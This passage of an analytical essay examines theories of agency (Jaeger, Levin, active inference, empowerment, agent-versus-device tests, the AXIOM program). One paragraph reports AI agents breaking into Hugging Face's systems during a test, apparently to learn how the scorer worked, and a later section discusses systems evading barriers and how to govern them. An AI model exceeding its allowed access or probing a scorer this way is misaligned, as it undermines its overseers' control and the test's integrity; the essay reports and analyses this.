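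He grants that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, in the sense that they can choose among tasks or objectives without direct human involvement. But he thinks someone has always fixed the range of choices. Even a language model with very general abilities has the task of finding correlations in data to complete text.

That last step confuses the training process with the trained model. Kulveit and colleagues note that a model need not share the objective of the process that produced it. Evolution favoured whatever led to more descendants, yet many people want few children or none. Training may likewise leave a model with tendencies that no developer specified. This weakens Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside agents, at least if he means that someone chose them. But it does not show that the model set its own goals, because a tendency can be an accident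 of training.

One can also object that organisms did not choose their basic goal either. A bacterium inherits the organisation that keeps it alive. Jaeger's best answer is that the bacterium upholds the goal by its own activity, wherever the goal came from. If it stops pursuing the goal, both the bacterium and the goal disappear, whereas a chess program's objective stays the same however often it loses. This is a better argument than the one about who supplied the goal, but it applies less well to people, who often pursue aims that do nothing for their survival. Jaeger acknowledges suicide as an exception and explains most other self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives and fellow members of the species, but neither category covers a slave who risks his life by revolting for his own freedom.

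Another part of Jaeger's case has become harder to defend. He holds that algorithms are confined to a "small world" of well-defined problems and so cannot handle common sense or ambiguity. Barandiaran and Almendros, who are themselves skeptical of machine agency, report that language models have passed several tests of common sense that researchers had designed to be difficult for them. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but then success at a task could no longer count as evidence for either side. His argument about self-maintenance is unaffected, because it does not depend on machines performing poorly.

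### Levin on AI

Levin rejects the contrast Jaeger starts from. He told Thought Economics that treating "machine" as a meaningful distinction is "total nonsense". He argues that people who say they have real minds and an AI is only a machine are themselves made of chemicals that obey the laws of chemistry. He adds that nobody has explained why proteins can support a mind but silicon cannot.

Jaeger's argument is a partial answer, because he says living and non-living things differ in their organisation, not in what they are made of. The relevant question is whether a system produces itself, and silicon might in principle do that too. Levin does not address this in the interview, though he offers a reason to think it is the wrong question. He imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life on Mars and wants a human companion. She probably doesn't care about the companion's genome or organs.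 She may care about the size of its cognitive light cone and whether it shares her concerns about existence. The example is persuasive about companionship, but something could be an excellent companion without having set its own goals.

Levin also imagines a shiny metal visitor that rolls out of a spaceship and hands its host a poem it has written for him. He says we have no proper criteria for deciding whether we may take the visitor apart to make a vacuum cleaner, and that we need such criteria before we can argue about AI. The visitor might well meet the criteria for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, but that would not settle Levin's question, which is about minds and how to treat them.

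He suggests that what a language model says may have nothing to do with any mind it has. He points out that when a chatbot denies having feelings, its developers have made it say so. Evolution has kept people's speech roughly consistent with their thoughts, but nobody knows how far this is true of language models. He calls this an open scientific question that his group is studying.

The warning about testimony is sound and applies equally to a chatbot that claims to have feelings. But the suggestion of a hidden mind needs its own evidence, and Levin relies on the sorting algorithms, whose clusters seem to result from differences in speed. An agent's words can also affect its actions. If it writes a plan and then follows it, editing the plan will change what it does. To look for an aim unrelated to the text, a researcher could apply Levin's usual test by finding something the model does that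 nobody trained it to do, obstructing it, and checking whether the model finds another way to do it.

These agents seem to rank surprisingly high on Levin's scale of persuadability, since a user can often change their behavior with a written argument. Levin reserves that level for beings like people. Before accepting the ranking, one would need to check that sound arguments work better than unsound ones of the same length and tone. If both worked equally well, the agent would be responding to the wording rather than the reasons.

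### Explaining an agent by its motives

People who investigate AI incidents already use the language of motives. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test. METR said in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

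In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) distinguish "agentic" systems, which give an impression of autonomy, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves. They class AI agents built on language models as agentic and, at present, only organisms as agential. They argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical description of what a language model computes, and may hide how it works. Although both work at the Active Inference Institute, they criticize active inference on the same grounds, arguing that its "beliefs" and "preferences" may be only an interpretation of statistical or physical processes.

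They are right that motives add nothing to the mathematics. But an investigator would not learn from a complete list of a model's parameters what to expect when someone blocks one route to the scorer. Hypotheses about motives predict that an agent trying to find out how it is scored will look for another route, while one that wants the answers will look somewhere else. Investigators can compare these predictions with the record and act on the hypothesis that fits better.

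A motive can explain an agent's behavior well without being the agent's own in Jaeger's sense. We can usefully say that a thermostat is trying to reach 20 degrees, even though the householder chose the temperature. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for autonomy, such as the formal tests of agency that some have begun to develop. They can also change the training and see whether the motive persists. If agents lost interest in the scorer once developers stopped rewarding high scores, the explanation by motive could still be correct, but the motive would have depended on the reward. If the interest persisted, it might be only a habit left over from earlier training. Persistence alone would not show autonomy, because even a bacterium does more than continue what it was doing. It acts in ways that keep it alive.

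## Measuring agency in a maze

Arguments over whether a machine is an agent often depend on definitions, so a way to measure agency would help. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Friston, propose one in *Active Inference*. They designed a small maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, and calculated how much control a program in the maze has over what it will observe next. It has 1 bit of control at the start, 0 bits in a dead end, and about 1.585 bits after consulting a cue. The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers describe places in the maze more than the program moving through it, so they are a weak basis for the paper's advice on governing AI.

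### Expected free energy

Wilson and colleagues think AI researchers rely too heavily on autonomy and the pursuit of goals when defining agency. Their definition follows the philosopher Donald Davidson. An agent's actions must be intentional (they rest on its own beliefs and desires), rational (they follow from those beliefs and desires) and explainable (an observer can trace them to the beliefs and desires that caused them). A man who takes an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and believes it will rain meets all three conditions.

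In active inference, an agent's beliefs are its estimates of hidden states, and its desires are its prior preferences. Variational free energy scores a guess about observations that have already arrived. To choose between actions, an agent has to score observations that have not arrived yet. Expected free energy does this by averaging over the observations that the agent predicts for each action:

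*G* = −⟨ln *p*(*o*)⟩ − expected information gain

Here *p*(*o*) is the preferred probability of an observation *o*. The first term is large when the agent expects observations it does not prefer. The information gain is how much the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden states. The agent takes the action with the lowest *G*, so it sometimes accepts less preferred observations to learn more about those states.

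The program in the maze can enter the left arm, enter the right arm or visit a cue. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and an arrow at the cue points to it. Once the program enters an arm, it stays there and keeps getting the same observation, so the best plan is to visit the cue first and then follow the arrow. However, Wilson and colleagues let the program plan only one move ahead, so its plans cannot include both steps.

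Suppose the program's preferences are 0.80 for cheese, 0.02 for a shock and 0.09 for each arrow. If it turns right at once, it has an even chance of cheese or a shock, so the first term is the average of 0.22 and 3.91, or 2.07. At the cue it expects an arrow, so the first term is 2.41. If only this term counted, the program would turn right at once. But the arrow also provides one bit of information, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, which lowers the cue's expected free energy to 1.71, so the program visits the cue.

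This result depends on how the group defined the hidden states. In their model, Left and Right both lead to one hidden state that produces cheese or a shock at random, so a program that finds the cheese has learned nothing. If the hidden state were the location of the cheese, turning right would reveal it as surely as reading the arrow. All three actions would then gain one bit, the gamble's expected free energy would fall to 1.37, and the program would choose the gamble. A program that could plan two moves ahead would not need curiosity in this maze. Reading the arrow and then eating the cheese would score 2.63 (2.41 + 0.22), where lower is better, while gambling twice would score 4.14 (2.07 + 2.07).

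### Bits of control

To measure agency, the group uses empowerment, which Daniel Polani, a member of the group, and two colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry about its later observations:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *O*)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions *A*. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *O*) is how much knowing which action the system took reduces uncertainty about the next observation *O*.

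At the start of the maze, Left and Right have the same possible results, so they count as a single action. Suppose the program visits the cue half the time and enters an arm the other half. Cheese, shock and the two arrows are then equally likely, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the action is known, two equally likely observations remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The difference is 1 bit, the most that any way of choosing can give. If the program chose Left, Right and the cue a third of the time each, the difference would be 0.92 bits.

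| Position | What each action leads to | Empowerment | Level of agency, according to Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left or Right: cheese or shock, evenly. Cue: either arrow, evenly | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | Intermediate |
| In an arm | The same observation again, whatever the action | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | Low, or zero |
| At the cue, after reading the arrow | Cheese, shock and the arrow, one for each action | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits | High |

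The group calls these levels "phenotypes", by analogy with psychiatry, where researchers fit a model to a patient's behaviour to find the parameters that explain the symptoms. But a phenotype should belong to an individual. A program that plays this maze perfectly has intermediate agency at the start, high agency at the cue and none when it reaches the cheese, even though its rules and preferences stay the same.

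The formula also omits two of the three parts of the group's definition: preferences and a rule for choosing actions. A program that preferred shocks, or one that tossed a coin at every turn, would still score 1.585 bits at the cue if it had the same beliefs about what its actions do. The measure applies equally well to a governor. If the steam valve had eight settings, each leading to a recognisably different engine speed, the governor would score log₂ 8, or 3 bits, nearly twice the maze program's best score.

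Wilson and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of the actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. They make the two equal by giving the program correct probabilities. Otherwise, a program could raise its subjective score by being wrong. If it were certain from the start, without evidence, that the cheese was on the right, it would expect a different observation from each action and score 1.585 bits immediately. An onlooker who could see the cheese would also calculate 1.585 bits at the start. The cue changes the program's knowledge, since the moves would have had the same effects without it.

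The group reports that the score also depends on which observations one counts. In the version of the maze in pymdp, a widely used software package for active inference, the program observes its position, its reward and the correct side separately, which makes 24 combinations. Each action leads to different combinations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. This is why the group built a simpler maze. Painting the two arms of that maze different colours would undo the simplification, raising the starting value from 1 bit to 1.585 bits without making the cheese easier to find.

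As a remedy, they suggest counting only the observations about which the agent has preferences. In the pymdp maze, only the reward then counts, which restores the values of 1 and 1.585 bits. This is a sensible improvement, but the programmers wrote the preferences that determine what counts.

Preferences can also be included by calculating what the group calls actual empowerment, which counts only the choices that the agent's goals leave open. In Polani's example, a footballer with the ball has many options, but in front of an open goal his wish to score leaves him only one. By this measure the program that loves cheese, the most single-minded agent, always has 0 bits, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. Wilson and colleagues consider this measure too narrow for their purpose, but a measure that leaves out what an agent wants is hardly a measure of intentional action.

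The main hypothesis is that exploring increases empowerment. In one sense this is true of any learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Someone who is 90% sure that a wall switch works has about 0.76 bits of control over the lamp. After she tries the switch, she has 1 bit if it works and none if it doesn't, or 0.9 bits on average. Mutual information is a convex function of the probabilities that link actions to observations, so the average after learning can't be lower than the value before. This result doesn't rely on free energy, but it does assume that the learner keeps the same options while she learns. That assumption fails for a rat that enters an arm of the maze to see what is there, because it loses all its control in the process.

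### From bits to governance

Wilson and colleagues end the paper by proposing that control should move from outside a system to inside it as the system's empowerment rises. They say that zero-agency systems respond only to external constraints such as physical barriers, and that intermediate ones respond to direct controls and to changes in their preferences. High-agency systems, in their view, need "internalist governance", meaning social or normative input that engages the system's own model.

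They did not test any of these controls, and their maze suggests that the conclusion is wrong. Suppose someone shuts the door to the right arm just after the program has read an arrow pointing right. The program is at its most empowered, yet the door stops it completely. If trying to go right leaves it still looking at the arrow, its empowerment also falls to 1 bit. External barriers work on empowered systems by removing options. Since the level of empowerment depends on the program's position, a regulator who followed this advice would have to change the form of control at every move.

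The idea behind the advice is reasonable, because a system with many options can get around a barrier in ways its designers did not anticipate, so it is safer if its preferences don't lead it to try. But this argument depends on the system's ability to plan and on its preferences, and the maze study varied neither. Researchers could test the idea by giving several programs the same forbidden goal, closing the obvious route, and comparing how often they find another route with how often they try after programmers have altered their preferences.

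Wilson and colleagues also link agency to responsibility and to the prospect that AI systems will set their own goals. Their program does not set its own goals, because they gave it its preference for cheese. They remark that an action on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, which applies to their program too. Measuring a program's agency in bits does not establish who is responsible for what it did. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that computer scientists and lawyers use "agent" differently. In computer science an agent is a tool that extends what people can do, whereas in law an agent extends the legal personality of the person it acts for.

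### Device or agent?

Other researchers have proposed tests of agency that do not assume active inference. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. A device description says what the system does in response to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will pursue it efficiently, with occasional mistakes. The test starts with even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that the system is an agent:

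*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

Here *M*ₐ is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions together, and *M*_d is its probability under the device descriptions. A description that could have fitted almost any behaviour assigns a low probability to the one that occurred, so the test penalises needless complexity.

The test case was a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions predict each move from the previous move and the square in front. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because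 the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

Whether a triangle counts as an agent or a device depends on the available descriptions. One triangle set out for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. If the agent descriptions allow for a change of goal, this triangle is clearly an agent, but if they don't, a device description predicts its path better. The test assigned a 92% probability of being a device to a triangle that moved at random, although neither type of description predicted its path well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer and call it a subjective probability.

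They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because the device description, "If it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature close to the target". For Watt's governor, the device description is somewhat better, because the rule that connects the arms to the valve predicts that extra looms will slow the engine permanently, while the goal of a constant speed does not.

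The result is different for a trained policy, the part of a game-playing program that turns a position into a move. Orseau and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal of winning takes only a few words to state. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the agent description, because predicting a move from the goal also requires knowing how to play Go well, and the test treats that knowledge as given.

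### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly without trying to. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

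The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with a probability of 0.9 and in the left with a probability of 0.1, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way from its choice. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If the mouse instead slides the wrong way three times in four, that probability falls to 0.30, and it should choose left. An experimenter can make the ice more slippery, give the mouse enough trials to notice, and see whether it switches to the left.

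The method also distinguishes an agent's goals from its means of reaching them. The experimenter can arrange things so that the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Under some assumptions, including that agents respond in the best possible way, Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system.

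By this standard, neither a thermostat nor a governor is an agent. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. If an engineer reverses a governor's linkage, so that rising arms open the steam valve, the engine will run faster and faster. But engineers who knew about the reversed linkage would have built a different governor, so Kenton and colleagues would count a governor together with its design process as an agent. They treat a trained policy in the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but once the parameters are fixed, the policy generally does not adapt. A policy with a memory might adapt after a few unexpected results.

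| System | Which description predicts it better? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | Device, slightly | No |
| Ashby's homeostat | About equal | Yes |
| AlphaGo's policy network, after training | Agent | No |
| The maze program of Wilson and colleagues, with fixed beliefs | About equal | No |

Only the AlphaGo row comes directly from the two papers, and there Kenton and colleagues discuss trained policies in general. The other rows apply the papers' definitions to new cases. The homeostat passes the second test because, if someone reversed one of its connections, it would rewire itself until it settled again. Kenton and colleagues say that their definition may elaborate on the cybernetic one, and a simple cybernetic machine does meet it. The maze program fails because its beliefs are fixed, so if the arrow began to point at the shock,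 the program would follow it there every time. A program that could revise its beliefs between trials would soon go the other way.

The two tests disagree about the trained policy because they measure different things. Someone who has to play AlphaGo tomorrow can usefully assume that the network has the goal of winning. Someone who wants to know what it will do after a rule change needs to check whether it is still learning. Kenton and colleagues point out that simple systems derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. At least for governors and frozen policies, that process also sets the norm.

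Their test also depends on the observer, because whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the model includes. If someone leaves out the true goal, the test will identify whatever leads to it as the goal instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on their work, identifies a further problem. Their method needs separate variables for the rules by which things affect each other. One can write essentially the same model without these variables, but the method detects an agent only when they are included. The newer paper avoids this by defining its measure for ordinary causal models, and adds that the earlier method is theoretical and can't be applied in practice.

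### Programs built on active inference

Engineers who build a program on active inference write in its beliefs and preferences or specify how it will learn them, so they do not need to infer them. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) argues that active inference suits robots. He says a team of toddlers would probably beat today's champion humanoid robots at football. His proposed robots would perceive, learn and plan using one kind of calculation, in which many small units exchange messages whenever new data arrive. If the battery ran low or a decision became urgent, the robot could stop the exchange early and act on a rougher estimate. The design is plausible as engineering, but de Vries states that he does not compare it with existing methods on benchmarks.

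*AXIOM* (2025) describes a program of the same name that learns simple arcade games from the pixels on the screen. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third learns common kinds of motion, such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns when objects switch from one motion to another, for example when a ball hits a paddle. The program adds new components when the existing ones explain an observation badly. Every 500 frames, it uses Bayesian model reduction to merge redundant components.

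The developers compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games, with 10,000 steps per game and ten runs of each program. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games and tied for the highest in two. It did worse than both programs in the other two, Cross and Drive, although the developers report that it matched or beat them in every game. In Cross, it averaged −68, compared with −48 for BBF and −27 for DreamerV3. AXIOM was also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

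These results are good for so little practice, but they support active inference less than they seem to. AXIOM chooses actions by expected free energy, with the game's reward in place of the preferences. (The printed formula subtracts the information gain, but the discussion of the results makes clear that it should be added.) The developers also ran a version without the information gain, which chooses actions only by expected reward. This version had a higher average score in eight of the ten games. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but in Cross, removing the information gain raised the average from −68 to −7. The information gain clearly helped only in Bounce, where the average was 27 with it and 8 without. The developers explain that it can draw the program toward states that are informative but lower its score.

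AXIOM's advantage probably comes more from its assumptions about the world. Its designers built in the assumptions that scenes consist of objects, and that these objects move in simple ways and rarely affect one another. They also designed the ten games, in which all of this is true. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes these as the kind of dynamics found in arcade games. The developers acknowledge that people engineered the assumptions, and they leave richer games, such as Atari games or Minecraft, for future work.

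There is little independent evidence of how well AXIOM performs. VERSES, the company behind it, reports an overall score of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for DreamerV3, and says that an independent laboratory validated the results. The validation report, by Soothsayer Analytics (2025), covers the theory and the program's performance on the same ten games, and VERSES publishes it on its website. Such a check can catch errors, but it can't show how AXIOM would perform on games designed by others. In *Active Inference Research*, VERSES also claims that its robotics software succeeded on Habitat, a benchmark from Meta.

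In June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it was ending its AI operations. A company's finances are poor evidence about a method, but the decision makes further tests by AXIOM's developers less likely. Others are still working on scale. *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a game similar to Pong that is meant to take active inference beyond environments with only a few variables.

### More of an agent, or easier to read?

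AXIOM's model is unusually easy to inspect. In a game where the player has to hit a ball, its developers could plot where on the screen the program predicted a punishment, and the plot showed the place at the bottom where a missed ball goes. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, they could see that the program had classified them as new types of object, and they could restore its performance by telling it to identify objects by shape alone. Nobody could do this so directly with DreamerV3, because its model of the world is in a neural network whose parts don't have labels like "shape" or "colour".

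Even in a maze, knowing an agent's preferences is not enough to predict what it will do. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) trained agents with different forms of preference to reach the far corner of a grid of nine squares. Of the 256 possible plans, only the six with two moves down and two to the right succeed. The agents had no record of their moves, so they had to infer from their observations which plan they had followed. The form of their preferences affected this inference and, through it, how well they did.

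Wilson and colleagues treat being explainable as part of being an agent. This seems wrong, because it makes agency depend on the observer's tools. A woman whose motives baffle everyone is no less an agent for that, and she will not become more of one when neuroscientists learn to read her brain. Their criterion of rationality has a similar weakness. They say that an active inference agent always decides rationally given its model, and that odd behaviour must come from wrong beliefs or unusual preferences. An observer can check this claim for a program whose code is readable, but for any other system the observer can make every action rational by choosing suitable preferences, as Baltieri and colleagues did for the governor.

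Using a model, rather than just having a readable one, does seem to make a difference. In this maze, a table with three entries would behave exactly like the program: go to the cue, go left if the arrow points left, and go right if it points right. But if a programmer corrects the program's belief about the arrow, the program works out the new best move by itself. With the table, she would have to rewrite the entries one by one.

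Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), working within the free-energy framework, argue in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* that flexible behaviour is not enough for cognition, because cognition requires an organism to detach itself from the present and consider possibilities that are not actual. Unlike the governor and the table, the maze program does this, though only one move ahead.

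AXIOM's developers could swap the left and right controls halfway through a game to test whether explicit beliefs do more than make what a system has learned easier to see. So far they have changed only the colours and shapes of objects. AXIOM learns as it plays, so it should learn the new controls, which would make it an agent by Kenton and colleagues' standard. BBF and DreamerV3 also learn as they play, so they should adapt too, perhaps more slowly. If all three adapted, they would all count as agents, and AXIOM would differ from the others mainly in how quickly it learned and how easily its developers could see what it had learned.
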